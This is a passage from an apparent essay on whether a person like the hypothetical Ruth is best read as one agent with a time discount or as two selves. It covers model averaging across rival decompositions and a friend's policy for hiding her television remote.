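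This is a good reply when the longer account only adds something to the shorter one, as with the angels. It is less convincing for Ruth's two selves, which are an alternative to the discount rather than an addition to it. Brevity contributes only 2 bits there, but that can be enough to change whether she gets to watch television.

### Keeping several decompositions

Perhaps there is no fact about which of two tied accounts is the right one. On this view, dividing a person into subagents is a way of interpreting her, and more than one interpretation can be correct, much as Dennett thought that rival patterns in the same data could both be real. Ruth's case gives the view some support. If two accounts agree about all her choices, her brain activity and the result of every experiment, it is hard to say what else could make her one person with a discount rather than two selves with different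 horizons.

An observer who takes this view can keep several decompositions and report the range of answers they give. Giacomini and colleagues developed a method for doing this with economic models, some of which give a single value for the quantity of interest while others only limit it to a range. They weight each model by its probability and report the range of possible averages. Suppose the recommendation under the single-agent account is to hide Ruth's remote six evenings a week, and under the two-self account it is two to four evenings, depending on what counts as fair. If each account has a probability of one half, the averages run from 4 to 5 evenings. If the single-agent account has the 80% probability from the first code, they run from 5.2 to 5.6. A friend who doesn't trust any code can only say that the answer is between two and six.

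Even this friend needs to filter out the accounts in which Ruth wants nothing, or wants the opposite of everything she seems to want. The friend could then ask Ruth in the morning and again after dinner whether to hide the remote, and hide it only if she says yes both times. If Ruth is a single agent, she will lose some evenings of work under this policy, but if she has two selves, the policy will never override either of them.
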